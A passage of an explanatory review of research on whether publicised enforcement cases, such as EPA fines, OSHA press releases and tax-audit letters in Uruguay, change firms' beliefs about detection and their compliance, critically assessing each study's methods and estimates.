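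The rise in violations still doesn't show what managers were thinking. They may have realised that nobody was looking into the plant any more, and correctly lowered their estimate of detection. They may have expected the same chance of being caught but less damage to their reputation, with no local paper to report the violation. Or they may have stopped reading about penalties at other firms. Only this last change concerns how enforcement news reaches them, and it seems the least likely to explain much of the result, because a listed company has a head office and lawyers who can follow enforcement without the local paper. The study probably measures lost detection and lost publicity together, and its results don't separate the two effects.

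### What an announcement could add

None of these studies held enforcement constant and varied only whether the regulator publicised it, so they can't directly measure what an announcement adds. They do show that word of mouth can be slow and reach few firms. The 4,209 American firms assigned a visit shared preparers with at most about 96,000 other employers, or 1.5 percent of the 6.5 million that file payroll tax returns, and those employers took most of a year to respond. In principle, a press release could reach the rest within a day.

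It is less certain that a press release would influence them. In the cases where word of mouth worked, the news came from someone the firm dealt with or worked beside, and in Uganda it concerned the firm's own returns. A press release about an unfamiliar firm has neither advantage. Johnson's results for OSHA's press releases also come from employers near the publicised violator, so distance may limit the influence of official news as well.

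An announcement can also spread news that the firms involved would rather keep quiet. If South African owners talk mostly about audits they passed, their neighbours learn that auditors visit but hear little about what happens to evaders. A regulator that publishes only penalties leaves out the audits that found nothing. A firm that heard from both sources could judge the chance of an audit from its neighbours' stories and the penalty for failing one from the regulator's announcements.

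## Do published cases change what managers believe about detection?

Tax receipts and inspection records show only what firms did after enforcement news reached them. To learn what managers thought, researchers have to ask them, and few have. The main evidence is an American survey about published penalties and a Uruguayan experiment with letters about audits. Neither study clearly showed that better conduct depended on managers thinking detection had become more likely.

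### What managers remember

Thornton and colleagues chose eight signal cases, including the Denver electroplater and the Kentucky acid leak, from 112 press releases in which the EPA's headquarters announced completed enforcement actions in 2000 and early 2001. For each case they drew a random sample of facilities in the same industry and area, and telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at each facility. Four in five agreed to an interview, for a total of 233 respondents. About 70 percent of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees.

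The interviewers asked respondents how many recent penalties they could think of and whether they could describe a particular one. They then described the violation in the signal case from the respondent's industry and asked whether it was familiar.

| What respondents knew | Share |
|---|---|
| Recalled at least one fine on another company | 89% |
| Could describe a particular case | 71% |
| Recalled at least one fine on an individual | 64% |
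| Recognised the signal case from their industry | 42% |
| Recalled at least one prison sentence | 31% |

Nearly everyone knew that regulators punish polluters, but few knew how often. The median respondent could think of eight company fines anywhere in the United States in the last year or two, although Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Respondents also remembered the unusual cases. Of the 107 who gave an amount for the fine in the case they described, 43 percent said it was $1 million or more, while the median fine in Louisiana was $16,750.

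News coverage may explain part of this. Thornton and colleagues searched for stories about forty randomly chosen EPA press releases, and only ten of the releases had led to more than fifteen stories each. Wide coverage seemed to require a fine above $4 million or a jail sentence longer than 41 months.

### Knowing more cases and expecting detection

The interviewers described a hypothetical plant that had committed the violation in the signal case and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that law enforcement would find out. The median answer was 70 percent, but answers ran from almost 0 to 100, and nearly a quarter of respondents said 25 percent or less. If the violation was detected, 92 percent thought a company fine was more likely than not, while just over half put the chance of a jail or prison sentence for the plant's owner or operator at 10 percent or less.

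If published cases make managers expect detection, managers who know of more cases should rate the risk of detection higher. Thornton and colleagues tested this, adjusting for industry, facility size and the share of the respondent's time spent on environmental work. None of their measures of knowledge had a statistically significant relationship with perceived detection risk.

Knowledge of cases was somewhat related to beliefs about punishment. Respondents who could describe more cases thought a fine more likely once the authorities had found a violation. Of those who had heard of the signal case, 59 percent still underestimated its fine by a factor of about ten, compared with 74 percent of the others. These managers may therefore have learned more from the news about what happens to violators who are caught than about the chance of being caught.

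Even so, 63 percent of respondents said that hearing about a fine or prison sentence at another company in their industry had led their facility to act. The most common response, at 57 percent, was to review existing environmental programmes, but 32 percent said they had installed new equipment. The odds of having acted were about 2.7 times as high for each further case a respondent could describe, up to the two that the survey counted. Managers who thought detection and a fine likely were not significantly more inclined to report action than managers who thought them unlikely.

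The survey did not ask respondents which penalty had prompted them to act. About 40 percent had heard of the signal case, and about 60 percent had acted on some case. If the two were unrelated, about 24 percent would have acted on the signal case. Thornton and colleagues think this is too high and guess that the share was 10 to 20 percent.

### What the survey could have missed

The survey compared managers at a single point in time, not before and after a published case. A case might have alarmed a manager years earlier, leading them to replace faulty equipment and feel safe by the time of the interview. The survey would record that manager as having acted and seeing little risk, even though fear of detection had prompted the action. The interviewers also did not ask directly whether a case had ever changed a manager's view of the risk.

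The question about detection was also about someone else's plant. Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that a manager who meant to comply may have estimated the risk for a flagrant offender. The violations were serious and the authorities had detected them, so the median of 70 percent is weak evidence of how managers rated the risk of detection for a small or well-hidden breach at their own facility.

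The survey also had few respondents who could serve as a comparison group, because 89 percent already knew of at least one fine. If the first case or two that managers hear about changes their beliefs the most, comparing those who know of five with those who know of fifteen would show very little. And in the updating model, even a careful reader need not raise their estimate of the risk of detection with each new case.

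Respondents who reported taking action may have wanted to look conscientious, as a reviewer of the paper suggested. Thornton and colleagues reasonably reply that respondents most often claimed only to have reviewed existing programmes, which does not look like boasting. But nobody checked whether the reported new equipment existed or whether compliance had improved.

The survey is therefore decent evidence that hearing about additional cases does little to raise the perceived risk of detection in a mature regulatory programme, but much weaker evidence that publicity has no effect on beliefs.

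### Reminder, reassurance or background fear

Thornton and colleagues think that news of penalties mainly reminds firms to check their own routines and reassures them that cheats get punished. The argument for the reminder is stronger, because it explains why remembering particular cases was associated with taking action while perceived risk was not, and why the usual action was a review. In the same researchers' longer interviews with chemical and electroplating firms, managers described enforcement cases as "head turners".

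The main evidence for the reassurance explanation is that 85 percent of respondents thought the penalty in the signal case reasonable once they heard what it was, and that many spoke of violators with contempt. One said of a punished firm that "they didn't care". But people can approve of a penalty even if their own compliance doesn't depend on it. The researchers did not ask whether managers would spend less on compliance if their competitors were getting away with violations, which they needed to ask to test this explanation.

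The longer interviews covered 34 firms in Washington State and Ohio. In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) conclude that implicit general deterrence, built up over years of inspection and enforcement, mattered far more than any particular penalty. Ninety percent of the electroplaters called the threat of fines and imprisonment a powerful motivator for their industry. But when they explained why they had taken an important environmental measure, only 12 percent mentioned a penalty at another company, while 24 percent mentioned one at their own.

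The owner of a small plating shop in Washington told interviewers that he had never been fined. He still thought detection would be easy because his was the only firm in the county using his particular chemicals, so anyone who found them in the water could trace them to him. He had also worked for a plater that the authorities had fined a couple of times. Since his belief came from his traceability and work experience, a press release about a distant competitor could have added little to it.

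Implicit general deterrence is hard to test, though. It would explain why knowing of more cases made no clear difference to beliefs about detection, but so would managers ignoring press releases or giving unreliable answers about risk. The wide spread of answers also fits poorly with the theory. Nearly a quarter of managers put the chance of detecting a serious violation at 25 percent or less, so the industry can't share a single strong assumption that violators get caught. A better test would compare firms under an old programme with firms under a new one.

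Other research raises the same doubt about the link between perceived risk and conduct. Gunningham and colleagues cite a 1991 study of nursing homes by Braithwaite and Makkai, which found virtually no correlation between how well homes complied and how certain or severe their managers thought punishment would be, except among certain minorities. Even where the two are correlated, fear may not be the cause of compliance. Thornton and colleagues cite a study of individual taxpayers by Scholz and Pinney (1995), which found that people who felt a stronger duty to report their income also thought they were more likely to be caught cheating. That sense of duty could explain both their honest reporting and their higher estimate of the risk.

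### Telling firms the odds

An experiment avoids some of these problems because it assigns the information at random. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2017), Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority, which posted letters in August 2015 that reached 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that pay VAT. The letters were private, discussed audits in general and named no punished firm, so they resemble an aggregate statistic more than a press release. But the researchers recorded both beliefs and tax payments, which the studies of tax preparers, trading partners and neighbours did not.

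In the main part of the experiment, 2,064 firms received a baseline letter with routine information from the tax authority. The others received the same letter with one extra paragraph in large, bold type. For the largest group, the paragraph gave the probability that the tax authority would audit that year's return within the next three years, along with the typical penalty for evasion. A second version stated that evading taxes doubled a firm's chance of an audit. A third listed the schools, police cars and doctors' hours that the country could afford if tax evasion fell by 10 percent, and its extra paragraph did not mention audits.

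| Extra paragraph | Firms | Effect on VAT paid, first year | Effect in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit probability and penalty rate | 10,272 | +7.0% | About half as large |
| Evasion doubles the chance of an audit | 2,039 | +7.1% | About half as large |
| What the extra tax would pay for | 2,017 | +5.1% | Close to zero |

The effects are relative to the baseline letter. All three first-year effects are statistically significant, but the second-year effect of the letter with audit statistics is not. For comparison, an outside estimate of VAT evasion in Uruguay is about 26 percent.

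Nine months after the letters went out, the authority emailed a survey to 3,867 of the firms. It asked for the probability that "a company like yours" would have its returns audited at least once in the next three years. Among firms whose letters had given no audit statistics, the average answer was 40.7 percent, while the true figure was 11.7 percent. Their average estimate of the penalty rate was 30.5 percent, almost exactly the true 30.6, so the owners were not simply bad with percentages. Bérgolo and colleagues suggest that owners overestimated the audit rate because of the availability heuristic, since audits are memorable and much discussed, while penalty rates are easier to look up.

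Firms that had received the true statistics gave a lower average answer, 35.2 percent. So the letter appears to have reduced the perceived probability of an audit while increasing the tax that firms paid. The standard economic model of tax evasion, which applies Becker's reasoning to taxpayers, predicts instead that firms will pay less tax when they think an audit is less likely. Bérgolo and colleagues fitted a version of that model to the firms' beliefs and calculated that each percentage point off the perceived audit probability would reduce VAT payments by nearly 4 percent. On that basis, a fall of 5.5 points should have reduced these firms' VAT payments by about a fifth.

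### How far beliefs move

Even after a letter from the tax authority told them the chance of an audit, owners still put it at three times its real level. Some had probably forgotten the letter, and some may never have read it. To see how strongly the rest responded, Bérgolo and colleagues used chance variation in the probabilities the letters stated. They had calculated each firm's figure from a random sample of fifty similar firms, and the figures ranged from 2 to 25 percent. For each extra percentage point in the letter, the probability owners perceived nine months later was about 0.4 points higher. The estimate is so imprecise that there may have been no response.

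Bérgolo and colleagues review experiments that told people the truth about inflation, the cost of living or house prices. People typically moved their beliefs about halfway towards the true figure. In the inflation study, this effect fell by about half within three months. If managers respond to enforcement news in the same way, a single announcement will bring their beliefs only part of the way towards the truth, and most of that change could be gone within a year.

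A firm's own audit history seems to affect its owner's beliefs more than the letter did. Owners whose firms had been audited in the past three years put the chance of a future audit at 63.9 percent, compared with 38.1 percent for other owners. This 26-point gap is nearly five times the change that followed the letter. Past audits may not have caused the whole gap, because tax authorities select riskier firms, which may have good reason to expect another audit.

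Evidence about individuals may not carry over to companies in general. Three-quarters of the firms in the Uruguayan experiment had five employees or fewer, so the firm's beliefs were mostly the owner's. In a company with a compliance department, the person who reads the news may also keep records of past inspections and consult lawyers, so a memorable case may influence them less.

### Was it fear?

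Bérgolo and colleagues argue that the letters frightened firms into paying. They use a theory called risk-as-feelings, in which people react to the thought of something alarming and ignore how likely it is. Psychologists call this probability neglect. The paper's title comes from the same idea, that audits scare firms as scarecrows scare birds.

The strongest support comes from the random variation in the audit probability stated in the letters. Firms told they had a 25 percent chance of an audit did not pay more than firms told they had a 2 percent chance. The paper's preferred version of the standard model predicts that each extra percentage point should raise VAT payments by about 4.5 percent. The estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the 95 percent confidence interval excludes anything above 0.41 percent. This is good evidence that the firms did not adjust their payments to the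 number in the letter. They may have been too frightened to care about the number, but they may also have ignored it or not believed it.

A second test used 4,048 other firms that the authority considered high-risk. The authority told each firm by letter that it would audit either 25 or 50 percent of the firm's group the following year, and it was committed to doing so. Bérgolo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups and count this as further evidence of probability neglect, but the result is less clear than that. Their estimate implies that firms facing the higher risk paid about 5 percent more VAT, close to the 7 percent effect in the main experiment, with a confidence interval from roughly a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise.

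It is also unclear whether firms that weigh the gains from evasion against the risk of a penalty would have behaved differently at audit probabilities of 25 and 50 percent. In the preferred version of the model, the authority has a 57.5 percent chance of catching evasion by means other than an audit. With a penalty of 30.6 percent, evasion becomes unprofitable once the total chance of being caught passes 1/1.306, or 77 percent, and an audit probability of 19 percent is enough to reach that. Firms that believed either letter would then have stopped evading, and the two groups would have paid the same. The version fitted to firms' own beliefs does predict a large difference, so what this test shows depends on which version is right.

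The evidence that perceived audit probability fell is weaker than the evidence that tax payments rose. Only 365 firms that received the audit statistics and 137 comparison firms gave usable answers, about 3.5 percent of the firms in those groups. Bérgolo and colleagues also note that causation could run the other way. Owners mostly knew that evasion attracts auditors, so those who had started paying more might reasonably have expected fewer audits. The survey also asked about "a company like yours", so owners who took the letter as a sign that the authority was watching their firm in particular could have become more worried about themselves while lowering their estimate for firms in general. The letter said recipients were chosen at random, but some owners may have missed or doubted this.

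Even so, the letter is unlikely to have raised the average perceived probability of an audit, because it gave figures of around 12 percent to owners who on average believed the probability was 40 percent. If firms had decided how much tax to pay based on those beliefs, their payments should not have gone up.

Explanations other than fear are still possible. The paragraph about schools and police cars raised payments by 5.1 percent, and judging by the reported p-values, the gap between this and the 7.0 percent effect appears to be well within the margin of error. Every firm had also read about audits. Even the baseline letter, reproduced in the online appendix to Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2021), opens by saying that the authority can carry out inspections and routine audits. If merely thinking about audits frightens firms into paying, it should have frightened the comparison firms too.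 Perhaps a bold paragraph of almost any kind from the tax authority makes an owner take the next return more seriously, acting as the kind of reminder that Thornton and colleagues describe.

Bérgolo and colleagues reject the explanation that the letter acted as a reminder, because they expect a reminder to wear off at once and the effect lasted for months. They also argue that if the letter had changed firms' routines, its effect would have stayed constant, but it declined. But routines can slip gradually, and a firm that tightened its bookkeeping in September might well be half as careful two years later. The experiment did not measure fear. Support for fear as the explanation comes from other evidence, such as a survey in which 61 percent of American taxpayers said that fear of an audit influenced how honestly they reported their taxes. The abstract of the published version, Bérgolo, Ceni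 and colleagues (2023), says that firms responded in a way the standard model can't explain, and does not mention fear.

### When managers know the odds

Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, studied whether managers would comply more if they believed detection had become more likely. Instead of relying on published cases to change managers' beliefs, they told managers the probability of detection. The respondents worked at 268 American chemical plants with permits to discharge wastewater, and most of them signed their plant's pollution reports. None of the plants had paid a fine for its discharges in the previous two years, so the study could not have relied on real penalties.

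Each respondent decided whether the plant would spend $10,000 a year on better maintenance, which would cut its chance of exceeding its limit and paying a $10,000 fine from 10 percent to 1 percent. The instructions ruled out bad publicity or any other harm from being fined, so R in the earlier notation is zero. After the first year, the interviewer told everyone that the plant had been fined, then asked about the next year under different conditions.

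| Situation | Chance of a fine without better maintenance | Size of fine | Average saving in fines from maintenance | Chose maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | $10,000 | $900 | 87% |
| After a fine, same conditions | 10% | $10,000 | $900 | 92% |
| After a fine, next fine larger | 10% | $20,000 to $200,000 | $1,800 to $18,000 | 97% |
| After a fine, next fine likelier | 20% to 99% | $10,000 | $1,900 to $9,800 | 97% |

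As a way of avoiding fines, the maintenance was worth its cost on average only for the quarter of respondents who faced a possible fine of $200,000. Raising the probability to 99 percent did not change this. Yet a large majority chose the maintenance each time, and 82 percent of those who answered all the questions always chose it. Choices in the first year depended partly on respondents' ratings of how much the plant's managers and environmental staff cared about the environment.

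Managers may have given the answer that sounded responsible, and only 27 percent of the plants that Earnhart and Friesen contacted took part. But the answers do not differ greatly from actual conduct. In a given month, more than 90 percent of such plants comply with their discharge limits, and on average they pollute far less than their permits allow.

Earnhart and Friesen conclude that managers respond equally to a higher probability of a fine and to a larger fine. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, students respond more to the size of the punishment, while in studies of ordinary crime its probability seems to matter more. These differences are a reason to be cautious about applying research on individual offenders to companies. However, the evidence for equal sensitivity is weak, because by the second year only about twenty respondents were still refusing the maintenance. Fourteen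 of them changed their minds when the fine grew, and fourteen did when it became more likely. With so few respondents, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Some respondents also changed their choice after being fined, although the interviewer stressed that the odds and amount of a fine were the same as before. Twenty switched to better maintenance and seven switched away from it. Earnhart and Friesen think being fined made managers more conscious of environmental management. No group repeated the choice without a fine, so some respondents may have reconsidered simply because they were asked again.

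Of the 238 respondents who answered every question, only four made choices consistent with weighing fines against the cost of maintenance. Two never chose maintenance, and two chose it only when the next fine was larger.

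## Do other firms comply more, and do they fear detection or being named?

Managers' answers about hypothetical fines can't show whether real penalties change how other firms behave. Researchers have to count violations to find that out, but regulators usually record a violation only when an inspector finds it, and publicity can change where inspectors go. Workers who read about a penalty at another factory may complain about their own factory, which brings an inspector and adds violations to the record even if no employer has changed its behaviour.

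### Violations that nobody inspects

Suppose an area has 100 workplaces. Ten are dangerous and have six violations each, while the other ninety are ordinary and have two each, for a total of 240. Inspectors visit the ten dangerous workplaces because of accidents there, along with ten of the ordinary ones. They record 80 violations, an average of four per inspection. After a press release, workers at ten more ordinary workplaces complain, and inspectors visit those too. They have now recorded 100 violations, an average of 3.3 per inspection. The recorded total has risen by 25 percent and the average has fallen by 17 percent, but the area still has 240 violations.

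In the appendix to his study of OSHA press releases, Johnson sets this problem out formally. He compares workplaces exposed to a press release with workplaces that were not, and splits the difference in violations per inspection into two parts:

difference found = change in conduct + change in which workplaces inspectors visit

The change in which workplaces inspectors visit can distort the result even if workplaces are randomly assigned to see the press release. Johnson gives the example of very dangerous workplaces that fix hazards and so avoid the accidents that would have brought inspectors. Suppose five of the ten dangerous workplaces in the invented area each fix the one hazard that would have caused an accident, so inspectors never visit them. The average again falls from 4 to 3.3, but this time the number of violations has also fallen, from 240 to 235.

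The two leading studies deal with this in different ways. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, used pollution reports that paper mills had to file every month whether or not an inspector came. Johnson used inspection records, but repeated his analysis on "programmed" inspections, which OSHA plans in advance for reasons unrelated to events at the workplace.

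| | Fines on paper mills | OSHA press releases |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An authority fines one mill | OSHA publicises penalties at one workplace |
| Firms that might respond | All mills under the same authority | Workplaces in the same sector within 5 km |
| Source of data on violations | The mills' own monthly reports | OSHA inspections |
| Years of the penalties | Around 1990 to 1996 | 2009 to 2012 |
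| Estimated fall in violations | 64% in the following year | 73% over the following three years |
| Favoured explanation | Mills expect the regulator to punish them | Employers fear how workers would respond to bad publicity |

### One fine and the other mills in the state

Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills under 23 regulatory authorities. They looked at limits on two common pollutants, suspended solids and organic waste that uses up the oxygen in water. The data cover nine years and include 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

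In the year after an authority fined a mill, the chance of a violation fell by about 64 percent on average across all the mills it regulated. The estimates for individual states ranged from 31 to 75 percent. In the second year the fall was about 27 percent, which was not statistically significant. A comparison without adjustments gives nearly the same first-year result, with violation rates 62 percent lower in years after a fine than in other years.

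The average authority saw only about two violations a year, so a 64 percent fall would mean little more than one fewer a year. Authorities that imposed fines may have had more violations to prevent.

The fined mill improved only slightly more than the other mills. Including its extra response raises the estimated statewide fall in violations only to 67 percent. Shimshack and Ward therefore attribute the fall to the regulator's reputation. They argue that a fine showed every mill that the regulator was willing to punish, and that the mills adjusted their beliefs much as people do in Sah's model.

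Measures milder than a fine had much less effect. Formal notices and administrative orders had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on other mills. An inspection reduced violations at the inspected mill over the following year, but by much less than a fine did, and this result lost statistical significance when Shimshack and Ward counted violations by mill instead of by discharge pipe. More frequent inspections across a state made no detectable difference. In an early draft of his study, Johnson writes that Shimshack and Ward found no effect from inspections without a fine, which is slightly too strong because they did find some effect at the inspected mill.

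The findings are better evidence about punishment than about detection. The mills reported their own violations, so the authorities already knew about them. Other mills could therefore learn little from a fine about whether the regulator would find out, but a lot about what it would do next, since authorities had imposed only about one fine for every eighteen violations. The fine probably raised the second factor in p, the chance of punishment after detection. This agrees with the survey of American facilities, in which managers who could describe more cases were more likely to expect a fine but not more likely to expect detection.

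Mills could also have responded to the fine by falsifying their reports, which would make compliance look better than it was. Shimshack and Ward checked whether, in the year after a fine, mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. This check is limited, because inspectors had to discuss their plans with the mill's managers beforehand and took samples on only about 40 percent of visits. Shimshack and Ward also point out that employees could go to jail for false reports, while an ordinary fine falls on the firm.

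A harder problem is that authorities did not choose at random when to impose fines. Violations would fall anyway if authorities tended to impose fines during unusually bad spells, but that seems unlikely to explain much, because the average fine came more than five months after the violation and a mill's bad spells had usually faded within four. However, a new governor who wanted tougher enforcement might bring in stricter permits and more warnings along with the fines, and mills might respond to all three. Only eight authorities imposed the 24 fines, so such a change in two or three states could have strongly influenced the result.

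Shimshack and Ward studied fines rather than publicity, and did not record whether an authority issued a press release or what managers at other mills had heard. The news may therefore have spread by word of mouth, as it seems to have done among neighbouring firms in South Africa. They also acknowledge that a fine may harm a mill through bad publicity, so some mills may have feared being named as much as paying.

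### The $40,000 cutoff

Johnson's study comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. OSHA did not tell employers about the rule. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, since the difference could be due to how strict the inspector was, but OSHA was more likely to publicise the $41,000 case.

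Johnson used this rule in a regression discontinuity, a method that compares outcomes just above and just below a cutoff. His outcome was the number of violations that inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector. He fitted one line to the cases below the cutoff and another to the cases above it, then measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The slopes of the lines account for any gradual effect of larger penalties, so the gap should reflect the effect of the press releases.

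Inspectors found an average of 2.3 violations at workplaces within 5 km of a penalty below the cutoff, and 0.40 fewer at those near a penalty just above it. But OSHA followed its own rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If the extra press releases caused the whole difference in violations, each one reduced violations at nearby workplaces by an average of about 1.7 (0.40/0.24), or 73 percent.

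Dividing by 0.24 magnifies the uncertainty as well as the effect. The standard error in Johnson's published appendix implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in violations that runs from about 19 percent to more than 100 percent, though a fall of more than 100 percent is impossible. The study is therefore good evidence that violations fell, but it gives a poor estimate of how much. The estimates become smaller and somewhat more precise over larger areas. In the table, each row includes the workplaces in the rows above it.

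| Distance from the penalised workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

Several checks support the result. Penalised workplaces on either side of the cutoff had similar numbers of past inspections and violations. Before 2009, only two OSHA regions used a $40,000 cutoff. Johnson found that during that period, violations at nearby workplaces dropped when penalties reached $40,000 in those regions but not elsewhere, so something else that changes at that amount is unlikely to explain the drop.

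Programmed inspections matter most for the measurement problem, because complaints and accidents can't trigger them. Penalties at nearby workplaces fell by about 43 percent in programmed inspections, compared with 45 percent in all inspections. The estimate for programmed inspections is less certain (p = 0.07), but there is no sign that a change in which workplaces inspectors visited produced the main finding.

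Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted that press releases had such wide effects. He said in a *Safety+Health* magazine article about Johnson's study that too many things influence safety to credit a press release with fewer injuries, and that he did not see a long-term effect from publicising one large fine. The regression discontinuity largely addresses the first objection, because those other influences should be similar just above and just below the cutoff. As for long-term effects, Johnson's estimates for the third year after a penalty are about as large as those for the first six months.

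### Fewer serious injuries

Employers can hide a violation, such as a missing guardrail, more easily than they can hide a death. OSHA inspects after a worker dies or at least three are hospitalised, so Johnson used the number of these inspections to measure serious accidents. If employers had responded to press releases only by hiding violations, accidents should have continued at the same rate.

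In Johnson's 2017 draft, groups of workplaces near one with a penalty above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer of these inspections over three years, a 47 percent drop. The number of programmed inspections did not change, so OSHA had not simply become less active in those areas. The published article also reports fewer injuries.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about a quarter. If press releases explain the whole difference, each one prevented about 0.5 serious accidents in a group that would otherwise have had fewer than 0.3. This is impossible, so chance probably made the estimate too large. Accidents this serious are rare, so a few more or fewer can change the estimate a lot.

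### Forty inspections or 210

According to the abstract of the published article, OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. The estimate was 40 or more in Johnson's 2017 draft. The 73 percent figure is the same in both versions. The inspection estimates differ mainly because Johnson counted the benefits over different areas.

The draft counted only workplaces within 5 km, where OSHA made about 20 inspections in each group. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28 to 48 percent. A fall of 73 percent is roughly two to three times as large, so Johnson multiplied 20 by two to get 40. He noted that 40 was probably a substantial underestimate because it ignored workplaces further away.

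The published figure extends to 50 km. Johnson told *Safety+Health* that OSHA makes about 311 inspections of similar workplaces within that distance over three years, that violations fall by 30 percent, and that a typical inspection reduces later violations by 48 percent. The calculation is then

311 × 0.30 / 0.48 = 194

which is close to 210, and rounding probably accounts for the rest. If an inspection reduced violations by only 28 percent, the answer would be 333. Keeping the 48 percent but using the confidence interval for the fall within 50 km gives anything from about 50 to 340 inspections.

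The comparison also favours press releases because it counts their effect on other workplaces, but counts an inspection's effect only on the workplace that OSHA inspected. Audits and visits by tax authorities changed the behaviour of other firms without any press release, and OSHA inspections may do the same. OSHA also could not replace inspections with press releases, because each press release reports an inspection that ended in a large penalty. Foulke similarly complained that an employer with 100 minor violations and a $5,000 penalty would get no press release, although its safety problems might be worse.

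### What were employers afraid of?

Both studies explain their results by reputation, but Shimshack and Ward mean the regulator's reputation for punishing violators, which affects p, while Johnson means the employer's own reputation, especially with workers, which affects R. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly responses from workers, such as quitting, demanding higher pay or turning down jobs. He argues that changed beliefs about OSHA's enforcement do not explain the results.

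Fear of detection and fear of being named are hard to separate. OSHA names an employer only after inspecting it, so a manager who sees no chance of an inspection has no reason to worry about a press release. If a manager expects being named to be very damaging, even a small rise in the perceived chance of an inspection adds a lot to the expected sanction.

OSHA's low penalties favour Johnson's explanation. In the years he studied, the average inspection led to penalties of about $4,600. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year, so the expected annual penalty for a typical workplace was below $50. If an employer came to believe that inspections were twice as likely, the expected penalty would rise by less than $50, which seems too little to persuade anyone to spend money on guardrails.

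However, the odds of being named were even lower, because only about 1 percent of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff. The typical workplace had roughly a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an inspection that could put it in a press release. If the publicity would cost the employer $1 million, its expected cost was about $100 a year. The chance was higher for workplaces with serious hazards, but managers who changed their conduct probably either overestimated their risk or weren't calculating it at all. If they overestimated it, their beliefs about detection matter a great deal to the result, even on Johnson's account.

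Anecdotes suggest that firms fear being named. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, reports that Starbucks ended its relationship with a flavouring manufacturer a week after an OSHA press release described safety violations there. It also reports that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about being fined. The lawyers' remark is second-hand and came through the agency that ran the policy. It also concerns only which outcome employers would dislike more, not how likely they thought either one was.

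Johnson tried to separate the two explanations with three tests.

#### Did the named workplaces improve too?

An employer that OSHA has just inspected and fined learns nothing about enforcement from a press release about its own case. Johnson therefore argues that if this employer improves more than one fined nearly the same amount without publicity, the reason must be something other than learning about OSHA.

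Johnson's published appendix shows that workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff had 1.4 (55 percent) fewer violations at later inspections than those just below it. But when he left out inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference shrank to 0.64 and was far from statistically significant, and penalties were slightly higher. The remaining inspections are the ones least affected by the measurement problem. In an earlier draft (Johnson 2014), the estimates for named workplaces were mostly insignificant and changed with the range of penalties he included.

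The larger estimate has the same problem as the one for injuries. If crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by about 20 percentage points, a difference of 1.4 violations implies seven fewer violations per press release, but these workplaces averaged only 2.5.

Even a reliable improvement could reflect fear of detection. A named employer might expect its workers, now better informed, to report the next violation, or expect OSHA to return to check on a case it had publicised. The 2014 draft found no evidence that press releases changed the chance of a later inspection, but the employer could still have believed they did.

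#### Did only the publicised violations decline?

OSHA's press releases describe the violations in some detail. If managers read the releases to find out what inspectors were looking for, they should have fixed those problems and left others alone. To test this, Johnson divided later violations at nearby workplaces into violations of the standards the penalised workplace had broken and violations of other standards.

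In the published appendix, violations of the same standards and other violations each fell by 0.22 per inspection. Violations of the same standards were less common to begin with, so they fell by about 25 percent, compared with 15 percent for other violations. In the 2017 draft, Johnson had reported a slightly larger fall in the number of other violations. The difference in percentages could mean that managers paid more attention to the hazards they had read about, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two falls differ.

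This is useful evidence against the explanation that press releases worked only by teaching employers what particular rules required. But managers who think an inspection is more likely and managers who fear being named both have a reason to fix everything an inspector might see, including hazards the press release never mentioned. Both explanations predict that all types of violation will fall, so the test doesn't show which is right.

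Neither explanation easily accounts for another finding from the 2017 draft, that workplaces in other sectors showed no improvement, even within 5 km. If a local press release had made managers think OSHA was more active in the area, or had started naming violators, some in other sectors should have reacted. They may not have seen the news, since OSHA also sent its press releases to trade publications. Or perhaps managers take such a case seriously only when they recognise the hazards in their own workplace, which would fit the idea that the news acts as a reminder.

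#### Did strong unions make the difference?

Johnson's best evidence comes from comparing places where workers had more or less bargaining power. He measured bargaining power by how often OSHA inspections in the county had found a union at the workplace, and by whether the state had a right-to-work law. These laws let workers covered by a union contract refuse to pay union dues, which weakens unions. Employers without a union may also improve conditions when unions nearby are strong, to keep their own workers from joining one.

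| Workplaces within 10 km of the penalty | Change in violations per inspection | Average without a press release |
|---|---|---|
| Counties where unions were common | −1.77 | 2.37 |
| Counties where unions were rare | 0.00 | 2.18 |
| States without a right-to-work law | −1.69 | 2.47 |
| States with a right-to-work law | +0.16 | 1.86 |

All of the improvement seems to have come from places with strong unions. This is evidence against the simplest detection explanation, that managers read the press release and conclude that OSHA is inspecting more. OSHA also inspects workplaces where unions are weak, so managers there should have reached the same conclusion and reduced their violations.

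The evidence is less clear than it looks in the table. Judging by the standard errors, the estimate for counties with few unions is compatible with a fall of nearly half. The gaps between the two groups of counties and between the two groups of states are both statistically significant, but not by a wide margin. The two measures also aren't separate tests, since right-to-work laws are most common where unions are already weak. The states also differ in other ways that could affect how employers respond to a federal agency.

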